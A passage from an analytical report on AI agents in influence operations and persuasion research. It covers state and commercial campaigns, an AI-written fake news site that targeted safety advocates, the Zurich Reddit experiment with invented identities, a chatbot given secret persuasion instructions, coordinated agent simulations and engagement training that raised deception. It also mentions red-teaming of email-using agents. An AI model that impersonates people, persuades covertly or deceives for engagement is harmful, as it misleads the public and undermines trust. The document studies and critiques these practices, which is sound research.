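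The same officials called the campaigns crude. They said investigators had traced the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to those countries' governments, and two Israeli campaigns to private companies. The officials spoke anonymously because they weren't authorized to discuss the subject publicly, so readers can't check how they knew that the agents were working on their own. Most of the published details concern Iran and one Israeli company.

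Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told Frenkel and colleagues that open models allow a new level of autonomy. They can run on an operator's own hardware, where no company can shut them down.

### Two descriptions of one Iranian campaign

Frenkel and colleagues write that Iran's agents created accounts posing as ordinary Americans in major cities. The accounts posted memes and anti-Republican views, tagged journalists and politicians, and had nearly 80,000 followers. A month earlier, Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) had described what is almost certainly the same campaign. Meta removed 4 Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts that supposedly belonged to activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as Atlanta and San Diego. The Instagram accounts had about 79,400 followers.

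In Meta's version, though, human "operators" managed the accounts and produced the posts, only some of which were AI-generated. The report also says Meta had not yet seen hostile groups use agents "extensively at scale".

Meta may use "operators" loosely for whoever is behind a network, and a platform can't always tell whether a person or an agent is using an account. US intelligence may have had evidence from the Iranian side. Agents may also have run the accounts on other platforms while people ran the 35 that Meta found, which a few people could easily manage by hand. On the four-step scale, the campaign was "delegated" if the officials are right and probably "approved" if Meta's description is literal.

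The newspaper also overstated Meta's certainty about automation. It quoted Meta as saying that AI was now part of systems that work "with minimal human intervention", but Meta's sentence continues "per unit of output" and says only that recent developments "suggest a transition" to such systems. The phrase "per unit of output" matters because a person who supervises 5,000 comments in an eight-hour day spends less than six seconds on each but still works a full day.

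### Comments for hire

Meta's most detailed example of automation is a commercial network based in Israel, with 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts. People set up its main accounts, which posed as local news outlets, religious organisations and activists in countries from France to Togo. Automated accounts used AI to write relevant comments under the main accounts' posts, to make them look popular. The operators called this arrangement "Mother-Child". They probably approved the main accounts' posts but left the comments to the AI, since they would have had little reason to read them first.

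Meta does not name the company, and Israel was not among the network's targets. Frenkel and colleagues trace a campaign about Israel's own coming election to IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. The campaign's agents replied to posts about the election and published content both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu.

IntelEye denies that it runs influence campaigns. Its co-founder Maor Sellek called the work "defensive research" into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse*. He said the company had bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked, and had given autonomous agents control of them. The agents commented on posts to boost engagement, without much success.

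IntelEye's admission is the best evidence of delegation in any of these cases because it comes from the operator, but it also suits the company. Saying that it was testing unsupervised agents lets IntelEye explain the accounts and distance itself from what they posted. The accounts posted on both sides of the argument, which is consistent with a test but also with an attempt to inflame the argument. Either way, the people who received the comments had not agreed to take part in an experiment, which was also Willison's complaint about the AI Village.

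### Drafting for people and running by itself

A platform usually notices a campaign once its posts are circulating, but a model's developer may see it being prepared, because operators ask the model to plan the campaign and write its material. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations using Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

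In several campaigns, AI did the work of a junior writer or sub-editor. One person in Kenya supplied topics, talking points and hashtags, and had Claude turn them into batches of 50 tweets meant to look spontaneous. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state media outlet, used Claude to turn local news and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. These campaigns were at the approved step. They would have existed without AI, but with more staff or less output.

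A pro-Awami League operation in Bangladesh was more automated. One person wrote a program that repeatedly prompted Claude for 15 headlines, 3 invented news stories and 15 image descriptions. Anthropic found at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, which corresponds to about 100 runs. A second program scheduled the finished videos on YouTube, sometimes months ahead. Anthropic calls this "semi-autonomous", but Claude never chose an action, so it was not an agent in the sense used here. The programmer set the format and schedule in advance and left only the details of the false content to Claude.

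Another operation did use an agent, which had long-term memory files and was shared by several people. Anthropic links the operation to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition movement, but could not verify how far the movement's leaders controlled it. The agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitated his style and held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know an AI was involved. A committee approved the operation's content, but live chats leave little time for approval, so the replies were probably delegated to the agent. However, Anthropic calls the account "AI-assisted", so a person may have sent some of the messages.

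This may be the most troubling case, even though it involved few people. The operation also compiled profiles of people inside Iran, including their arrest histories. Someone there could have confided in software they believed was a trusted friend, while its owners kept the conversation.

### A reporter called Michael Chen

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, received an email from "Michael Chen", who said he was a reporter for The Wire by Acutus. Chen asked for comment on a Tennessee AI bill. He had already written the headline, his questions were loaded, and he offered only a written interview. Calvin could find no such reporter and forwarded the email to Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies. Johnston concluded in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that software had written both the email and almost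 the whole site.

Johnston first used an AI-detection tool, which flagged the email. According to Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists*, a scan of the site's 94 articles classified 69% as entirely machine-written and 28% as partly so. Such tools make mistakes, and the site's own records are much stronger evidence. Its public code contained parts of an editorial dashboard with a "Generate Story Draft" button, and anyone with a browser could retrieve the production history of each article. Software reviewed the drafts, and the median time between fixing the first problem and the last was 44 seconds. The site typically published the article 10 seconds later. It published all 42 articles that the software had marked as needing revision.

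A person presumably started the process, although Tom's Hardware calls it fully automated, and could steer each story through the dashboard's field for background information. If a person then approved the article, 10 seconds was hardly long enough to read it. A person probably chose the topics, but the questions and the text were delegated in practice.

The site also contacted other critics of the AI industry. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* says that Chen wrote to the group in February about "escalating anti-AI radicalism". Futurism's *Pressing Matter* describes an article about John Sherman, an AI safety advocate who had made a remark about burning data centers. The site emailed every client listed by his consulting firm to ask whether they would keep working with him, which could cost him business even if nobody read the article.

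It is less clear who paid for this. The site's articles had been shared on X only four times, about half of them by Patrick Hynes, president of the PR firm Novus Public Affairs. An article also quoted him and took the same position as one of his firm's clients. Novus lists the consulting firm Targeted Victory as another client. Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded Leading The Future, a $125 million super PAC (a political committee that can raise unlimited donations) backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

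The evidence for Novus's involvement is fairly good. The link to the super PAC is much weaker, because the site also ran articles favourable to drug companies, the crypto lobby and several Senate campaigns. A PR firm with many clients might do the same. Johnston's headline says that the super PAC "appears to be funding it", whereas Futurism calls the connections "not a smoking gun". The Tom's Hardware article does not include a response from the site.

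### What operators may not know

| Campaign | Likely step on the scale | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan tweets | Approved | No audience outside its own network |
| Russian state-media desks | Approved | From about 2,000 views of one post to a live broadcast |
| Iranian meme accounts | Approved or delegated, depending on the source | 79,400 followers |
| Israeli "Mother-Child" network | Main accounts approved, comments delegated | 248,000 Instagram followers |
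| Bangladeshi fake news | Wording delegated, format and schedule fixed by a person | Several video channels, no sign of wider spread |
| Telegram impersonation | Replies probably delegated | One false headline sent to more than 30 contacts |
| IntelEye | Delegated | About 1,000 working accounts, little success |
| The Wire by Acutus | Topics chosen by a person, text delegated | Four shares on X |

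In the delegated cases, the operator set the goal, but the software chose much of the wording and sometimes the tactics and timing. An operator with a thousand accounts may never find out what the software wrote on its behalf. Even Sage, which published its agents' logs, learned that they had made false claims in emails to charities only after the emails had gone out.

Anthropic describes a Turkish company's platform that ran about a thousand fake X accounts to manipulate elections in Malaysia. Its dashboards showed the likes and views those accounts had generated, so a paying client could watch the numbers rise without reading any of the posts.

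A campaign's aims are also harder to infer from its posts when an agent writes them, because the agent may have improvised a strange message that analysts could once have attributed to somebody's strategy. An operator caught spreading a slander can blame the agent, much as MJ Rathbun's operator did, and that claim is hard to disprove without the agent's instructions and logs.

### Followers and opinions

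The Iranian accounts did better than most. Meta estimated their reach as "moderate" and called their engagement "meaningful but limited", according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists*. They also messaged prominent politicians and news outlets to propose collaborations, but none agreed. Many of the accounts' 79,400 followers may have been people who already disliked Republicans and enjoyed the memes.

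Other campaigns produced a lot of material but reached few people. A French advertising agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, with little visible response. A Russian network spent about $6,400 on Facebook and Instagram advertising for an invented think tank and its AI-generated analysts. The think tank had about 200 followers on each platform, so the network spent about $16 per follower.

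Anthropic rates the reach of these campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (content that stays in a single community) to six. The highest rating it gave was a four, for a Russian operation in the Central African Republic whose audience came more from daily broadcasts on a local FM station than from automation.

None of these figures measures whether anyone changed their mind. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns but says that questions remain about whether they affect public opinion. Answering them would require comparing people who saw the posts with similar people who did not. Researchers can make that comparison in experiments, which the next section describes, but they usually use messages they wrote or commissioned.

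The low engagement is partly a result of how investigators find campaigns. Anthropic banned some operations before they had built an audience, and it chose its cases because they were notable or new. Investigators are also most likely to miss agents that pass easily for people, so perhaps only the campaigns they catch are crude.

Campaigns that use open models will probably be harder to find early. Meta discovered the fake think tank after OpenAI shared information, and Anthropic found the Kenyan operation the same way, but no developer can monitor a model that runs on the operator's own computers. Platforms can still look for accounts that behave alike, which is how Meta detected most of the networks in its report.

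## Experiments and surveys on people who meet AI participants

Since 2024, several teams have run experiments on whether AI participants change people's minds, mostly by paying people to read or chat on a website built for the study. The best-known experiment took place on a real forum without its members' knowledge.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

On Reddit's r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta", so the forum keeps a public record of who says they were persuaded. From November 2024 to March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich tested AI-written replies there. Their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the procedure:

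1. Software selected new posts that a model could answer without knowing about events after 2023.
2. It assigned each post at random to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the post. Personalised replies also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their posting history. Community-aligned replies came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas.
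3. The models wrote 16 drafts, and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament.
4. An account posted the winner, typically about 15 minutes after the original post. A researcher reviewed each comment for harmful content.

The replies therefore count as approved on the four-step scale. Personalised replies earned a delta 18.0% of the time, generic ones 16.8% and community-aligned ones 9.0%. The human baseline was 2.7% for comments that replied directly to a post.

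The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only afterwards. The moderators informed members in April 2025 in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), listing some of the identities the AI had invented, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and the moderators said they would have refused permission. They also complained that the researchers had switched from the "values based arguments" their ethics commission had approved to personalised ones without consulting the commission again.

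Reports differ on the number of comments. The abstract gives 1,061 posts that received a comment, while The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* puts the total at more than 1,700 comments. The larger figure may include follow-up replies, and the experiment was still running when the team wrote the abstract.

Reddit called the study an "improper and highly unethical experiment" (Ho, 2025). 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* covers Reddit's legal response. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university formally warned the lead researcher but stood by its approval of the study. The university also told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would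 be disproportionate. The researchers still decided not to publish a full paper.

### What the deltas could show

Even with everyone's consent, the experiment could not have established that AI is six times as persuasive as people, because the team randomised the kind of AI reply but not whether a post got an AI reply or a human one. The team's software chose which posts to answer, and each AI comment was the best of 16 drafts, whereas the human baseline includes people who quickly wrote a single sentence. The abstract gives a fairer comparison, between the AI and individual members who had commented at least 30 times. The generic and personalised AI replies did better than about 98% of those members.

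The team also excluded posts that their authors later deleted, which left 478 of the 1,061. If people tend to delete posts after an unsatisfying discussion, excluding those posts would inflate the success rates. But even if every deleted post counted as a failure, and deletions were equally common in all three groups, the rates would be about 8%, 8% and 4%, still above the human baseline.

The invented identities are harder to correct for because the published figures don't separate replies that used them from replies that relied on argument alone. A reply from a supposed abuse survivor may persuade because of the experience it describes, which an honest AI could not claim. The comparison between the AI conditions is more reliable, and it provides little evidence that profiling people helped. The personalised replies beat the generic ones by only 1.2 percentage points, well within the margin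 of error.

The abstract also says that no user raised the suspicion that AI had written the comments, and presents this as a sign of how well such accounts blend in. However, the forum's Rule 3 normally restricts such accusations, so some members may have had suspicions and kept quiet. The moderators had to explain that the rule did not apply to discussion of these accounts under their announcement. Reddit had removed some of the accounts for breaking its terms before the experiment became public.

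A delta shows that someone was willing to say publicly that they had changed their mind, on a forum where doing so earns approval, but not whether they still held the new view a week later.

### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to a human or an AI conversation partner. Their four experiments cover 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was human.

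| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a canvasser from a firm that used to fundraise for the charity.

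The AI's lead seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true, and participants mostly could not tell which ones were false.

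When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Participants in those experiments had agreed to discuss a political topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that had to wait for the topic to come up. They built an assistant resembling ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary assistant, and one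 of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36. If opinions follow a bell curve, the covert arguments would move someone in the middle to the 51st percentile and the open conversation would move them to about the 64th. When opinions were treated as votes on a monthly payment of $1,500, the covert arguments shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The margin of error for the covert figure runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect on the vote could be zero.

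The difference arose partly because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen the assistant mention basic income, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page. Even with these additions, 40% never saw the assistant mention it.

The rarity of persuasive messages only partly explains the small effect of the secret instructions. The instructions raised the share of people who met such a message by 51 percentage points. If the whole effect came from those people, it averaged about 0.07 standard deviations per person (0.034 ÷ 0.51), only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The covert messages were also much weaker, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

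The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation because the researchers measured its effect immediately. The effect was 0.10 among people who had an opening for the covert message within a day of the final survey, which suggests that some of the earlier persuasion had worn off. But these people may have differed from the rest in other ways.

The covert group also rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were a little less willing to recommend it. A company that instructed its chatbot to argue harder would therefore risk losing users. However, the participants knew they were in a study and may have been more alert than ordinary customers.

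### From private chats to public threads

An agent account could be more or less persuasive than a private assistant. A private assistant has to wait for its user to mention the economy, while an agent account can search for people who are already arguing about basic income and reply to them. The Zurich accounts sought out people in this way on r/changemyview, where every poster had asked for counterarguments. Those requests created opportunities for persuasion that ordinary conversation lacks, so the accounts' high success rate is compatible with the covert assistant's tiny effect.

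Few people on social media will read 300-word replies for 14 minutes without pay. An account that writes at human length loses the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, but it can still match a coached debater in thousands of threads at once. Other users can also contradict it, and people may be reluctant to change their minds in front of an audience.

Public replies also reach people who read them without answering, and these readers may far outnumber those who answer. Neither the deltas nor the private chats measure how the replies affect them. To measure that, a forum would need to show a reply to some readers at random, hide it from others, and then survey both groups.

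### Whether an AI label matters

Labeling a message as AI-generated seems to make very little difference to how persuasive it is. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a policy message written by GPT-4o. Some were told that an expert AI had written it, some were told that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages shifted support by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed this by 0.1 points compared with no label, and any real effect was probably smaller than 2 points. However, older people responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

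In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested chatbot labels in live conversations with 1,500 British adults. An unlabelled chatbot shifted opinion by 12.6 points, and a prominently labelled one by 13.1. The label probably made little difference because 98–99% of participants in every group realised they were talking to a chatbot. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including which side it would argue for and that it was supposed to hide its aim, and the effect fell to 6.3 points.

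The disclosure about intent combined several facts, so the experiment can't show which of them made people more sceptical. Still, it suggests that people care more about a speaker's intent than about whether the speaker is an AI. A label that read "AI account, paid to promote this policy" might work better than the word "AI" alone, which is all that many disclosure rules require.

A field experiment on Reddit seems at first to contradict these results. Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, gave awards to relatively inexperienced users. The awards came from either an apparently human account that opened with "Hi, Reddit stranger" or one that said "I'm a bot, beep boop". Recipients were significantly more likely to reply to the apparent human. When the bot said it had picked the winner by lottery, recipients wrote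 less over the next 12 hours than people who received no award.

The effect of the lottery award is uncertain. The researchers compared nine groups on many measures and did not correct for the number of tests, so one or two surprising results could be due to chance. Like the Zurich team, they experimented on Reddit users without their consent, although their messages were short fixed texts and avoided sensitive topics.

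| Experiment | Sample | Difference between AI and human or no label |
|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | 1,601 people | None detected in opinion change, perceived accuracy or willingness to share |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 1,500 people | None of practical size in opinion change, warmth or perceived manipulation |
| Oda and colleagues | 2,442 posts and comments | Fewer private replies to an open bot |

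The results are consistent if a label affects how people respond to a social gesture more than how they respond to an argument. An award has value because a person chose to give it, so it loses much of that value if a script gave it, whereas a statistic about drug prices is equally useful from either source. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes an experiment on 955 people with a similar result. A chatbot that argued with facts weakened dubious beliefs whether or not people recognised it as AI.

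An average effect near zero could also result from opposite reactions cancelling out. Gallegos and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people rated news labelled as AI-generated as less trustworthy. Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages*, reports on research suggesting that arguments people would tune out from a human can seem more credible from an AI.

An important limitation of the persuasion experiments is that participants had to read the message or take part in the chat. On a real platform, people who see a label can scroll past, and the low reply rate to Oda and colleagues' bot suggests that some would. A label could then reduce an agent's influence by shrinking its audience, even if it had no effect on those who stayed. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that their result doesn't settle whether labels are useful in feeds, where readers may not know that an AI is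 involved.

### Agents in group discussions

Agents can also take part in a discussion without trying to win it. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) reports two experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 people, in which small groups discussed AI in healthcare for ten minutes. Three times during the chat, a bot compared the conversation with a list of arguments and suggested one that nobody had raised, typically starting with "Have you considered".

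Groups with a bot labelled as a moderator made about 10% more distinct arguments in the first experiment and 13% more in the second. The bot made up to three suggestions per chat, so an increase of one or two arguments may largely consist of people taking up its ideas. The bot was meant to have this effect, but the increase doesn't show that it made people more inventive. Calling the bot an AI made no significant difference. A bot presented as a regular participant worked less well, and in the second experiment it had no detectable effect on how many arguments individuals made.

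In the second experiment, however, people in most of the bot groups felt that the discussion represented their own and others' views less well, and people in all the bot groups reported less opportunity to contribute. The researchers found no change in how evenly people actually took part. A bot that keeps introducing missing arguments may give people the impression that their own arguments were inadequate.

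Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026), in *AI-human hybrid conversations*, put agents into slower discussions among 221 students, over nine threads and four days. Without AI, 63% of the students who posted got no reply, compared with 27% with a generic agent and 21% with agents that had individual personas. Most of this improvement came from the agents' own replies. Students answered one another about as often in the persona threads (0.50 replies each) as they did without AI (0.48), but less often in the generic ones (0.35).

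The better evidence of an improvement is that the students' posts became more varied when agents were present, with an average similarity of 0.30 or 0.31 instead of 0.40. Students without agents wrote mostly about shared holiday meals and football, while those with agents also brought up games, films and other holidays. However, the study had only nine threads across three conditions, and one talkative student could change the course of a whole thread.

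The persona agents also wrote in the first person in 94% of their posts and often shared personal experiences that no AI could have had. An invented Thanksgiving story raises the same problem as the Zurich team's invented rape, though it is much less serious. The generic agents used the first person in only 7% of posts and mostly asked questions. They produced about as much variety among the students as the persona agents did, and only the students who met the generic agents felt more heard than in the threads without AI. The experiment therefore gives forums little reason to let their agents invent personal experiences.

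The proportion of agents in a group may matter as much as their behaviour. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports on repeated games in which people and agents had to agree on how to describe things. When agents made up a small share of the group, they adapted to the people and helped them agree. With a middling share, neither side fully adapted, which unsettled the group. With a large share, the group reached agreement again, but on the agents' terms. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) found that networks of half people and half AI ended up less polarised than all-human ones, but they call this result preliminary. Lower polarisation is also not necessarily an improvement if people have merely moved towards what the model tends to say.

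An AI can help a group without joining its discussion. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some people reflected on an issue with an AI before discussing it with other humans. The gap between the most extreme opinions in their groups narrowed by 0.56 points during the discussion, compared with 0.45 in groups that prepared with static material and 0.37 in groups that did neither. Because static material also helped, only part of the improvement can be due to the AI. The AI did not appear to push opinion in a particular direction.

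### What people want and what they recognise

No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked directly whether people want AI accounts in their feeds. The closest is a Pew survey of about 5,000 American adults, summarised in Search Engine Journal's *Pew*. In it, 76% said it was extremely or very important to know whether AI or a person made a picture, video or text, but only 12% felt confident that they could tell. Someone who wants to know this might still happily follow an openly artificial account.

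Many people believe they regularly see AI on social media. In Verasight's *Eight-in-ten Americans see AI on social media at least sometimes* (2026), a survey of 1,000 adults, 36% said they saw it often and 20% said they always did. "AI" could include a generated picture posted by a friend, so the figures don't measure encounters with agents.

Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) reports that about 45% of adults reject treating false and harmful political content from AI as autonomous speech, and that 80% are concerned about AI bots answering surveys in place of people. Verasight's *Few Americans think platforms are responsible for AI content* (2026) reports that only 12% place the main responsibility for harmful political content on the platform.

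These attitudes predict behaviour poorly. Most people say they want to know when AI is involved, but participants in the label experiments were persuaded just as much when they knew. People may want the information for reasons of honesty or control and still find the argument sound.

People's low confidence in their ability to recognise AI seems justified. When Gallegos and colleagues showed readers an AI-written message without a label, 31% thought an AI had written it, 39% thought a human had, and the rest were unsure. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants failed to pick out the real Reddit conversation 39% of the time. If they were choosing between two, guessing would have failed 50% of the time.

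People also suspect AI in discussions where everyone is human. In Chakraborty and colleagues' all-human discussions, 61% of the students who answered the final survey believed that an AI had taken part, about the same share as in the discussions with agents. Being asked about AI may have led students to suspect it. But if members of ordinary forums are equally suspicious, many of the people they accuse of being AI will be human.

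Practice may help people recognize AI agents. *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026) describes a game in which middle-school students chatted with one another and with agents that imitated their writing styles. The students became more accurate with repeated exposure. Besides wording, they used social cues and the things an agent can't do without a body. These cues may be less useful on a public forum, where members have often never met and an agent can invent a personal history.

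## Laboratory and simulation studies of many agents talking

Experiments on people are slow, and they can go badly when participants have not agreed to take part, as the Zurich team's did on Reddit. Researchers who want to study a whole network, or behaviour that could hurt someone, often replace people with language models. They can then change one condition, rerun the simulation and compare the results, although these show only how models respond to other models.

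### Building a social network without people

*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) traces the approach to the 2023 *Generative Agents* study, which filled an artificial world resembling the game The Sims with characters driven by language models. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) is a typical recent example. Its team, based mainly at the University of Southern California, built a small imitation of X with 50 simulated users, all running on the same model, Llama 3.3 70B.

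Each user has a persona and a memory of its past activity. Forty are ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 US election. The other ten are campaigners instructed to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. In every round, the software shows each user up to 100 posts, half from accounts the user follows and half picked at random. A random draw helps determine whether the user posts, comments, re-shares or follows someone, and the model writes the text. After 50 rounds, the researchers count outcomes such as how many ordinary users adopted the hashtag. A round took about an hour to compute, which may be why they ran each condition only three times.

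### Ten campaigners with a shared aim

In the first condition, the campaigners knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they also met every five rounds to review their results and propose strategies, and another agent condensed the proposals into a top five.

| Outcome | Goal only | Teammates known | Strategy meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigners' re-shares that went to one another | 82% | 96% | 94% |
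| Overlap in what campaigners re-shared (0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Original posts containing the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Re-shares by ordinary users, per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary users, per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

The paper emphasises that knowing one's teammates worked almost as well as holding meetings, but the campaigners were already cooperating in the first condition, where 82% of their re-shares went to teammates. Random re-sharing would have produced about 18%, since each campaigner had nine teammates among the 49 other users. The hashtag, which only campaigners knew at first, was probably enough for them to recognise posts that served their goal.

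The effect of the teammates' names is also unclear. The main text says no condition included explicit guidelines for coordinating, but the appendix says the prompt with the names added "explicit instructions for coordination". The increase from 82% to 96% may therefore be partly due to those instructions rather than the names.

USC's own article, Ballon (2026), *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*, reports that a later run with 500 agents gave consistent results. Its full headline adds "Without Human Direction", but that is true only of the individual posts. People chose the candidate, the hashtag and the team, so the posts count as delegated on the four-step scale.

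### What the swarms article forecasts

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a much-discussed article in *Science*, extends this idea to real politics. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with lasting identities and memories that pursue shared objectives while varying what they write. The agents also adapt to reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. The 22 authors describe the harms as "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms and governments respond, but retellings often drop this qualification and mix the forecasts with measured results.

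| Claim | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with a shared goal amplify one another | Orlando and colleagues | Measured in a simulation |
| Planning together wins more re-shares from ordinary users | Orlando and colleagues | Measured in a simulation |
| Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout | Schroeder and colleagues, citing earlier research | Measured on a real platform |
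| Automated campaigns could change voters' beliefs | Luca Luceri of USC, quoted by Ballon | Forecast |
| One operator could run thousands of coordinated personas | Schroeder and colleagues | Forecast, though investigators have found networks of about 1,000 accounts |
| Swarms could test millions of message variants and spread the winners | Schroeder and colleagues | Forecast |
| Swarms could make a fringe view look like a majority view | Schroeder and colleagues | Forecast |
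| Manufactured doubt about electoral commissions could make postponed elections acceptable | Schroeder and colleagues | Forecast |

The Russian campaign gives some reason to doubt the forecasts, because 1% of users saw 70% of its content. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this to the limits of campaigns run by people, which they think AI could overcome. It could also mean that propaganda mostly reaches people who already agree with it, in which case producing more of it would have little effect.

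### Training a model to win approval

The USC campaigners used a fixed model. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied what happens when an audience's approval changes the model itself. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For social media, the training worked as follows:

1. The model read a real news article and wrote two posts about it.
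2. Twenty simulated readers, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different biographies, commented on both posts and chose one.
3. The researchers discarded the less popular post and trained the model to make the winner, and the reasoning that led to it, more probable.
4. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments, which could reveal what they had liked.

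The instructions told the models to be truthful, but the training rewarded whatever the readers preferred, not accuracy. The readers saw the posts but not the article, so they could not tell that a post claiming 80 deaths in a bombing had exaggerated a reported 78.

The table gives the results for text feedback. An untrained model would win half of its contests against itself, so a win rate above 50% is a gain. Another model, GPT-4o, judged which messages were deceptive.

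| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained version | Deceptive messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's most quoted result is that a 7.5% boost in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This result is for Qwen on social media, where disinformation rose from about one post in 60 to one in 21. Llama's engagement also rose, but its disinformation fell by more than a quarter. The other headline figures are less reliable as trade-offs because the abstract pairs the sales gain from one training method with the increase in deception from the other, and Llama's gain in elections with Qwen's harms.

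The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou gave the readers demographic profiles instead of biographies, misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric still increased. Election disinformation did not change on average, and posts encouraging unsafe behaviour became slightly rarer.

Real people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the simulated result. This is good evidence that the gain in sales appeal carries over to people, but nobody tested the political messages or social media posts on real people. People who know something about the subject might also be put off by a false claim that simulated readers accept.

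Most operators of agent accounts edit text files and do not retrain the model, so this result applies mainly to companies that retrain models on engagement data. The models on Moltbook were not retrained on votes, which may be why Li and colleagues saw no drift towards upvoted posts. Developers can also refuse to train a model on some content. OpenAI's service rejected El and Zou's attempt to train GPT-4o-mini on election content, but they found no comparable restriction on sales or social media.

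### Live agents with email and chat

In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks using email and the chat service Discord to try to make six OpenClaw agents misbehave. Shapira and colleagues describe eleven representative cases. Most concern security, such as leaking information or obeying strangers, but the last concerns defamation.

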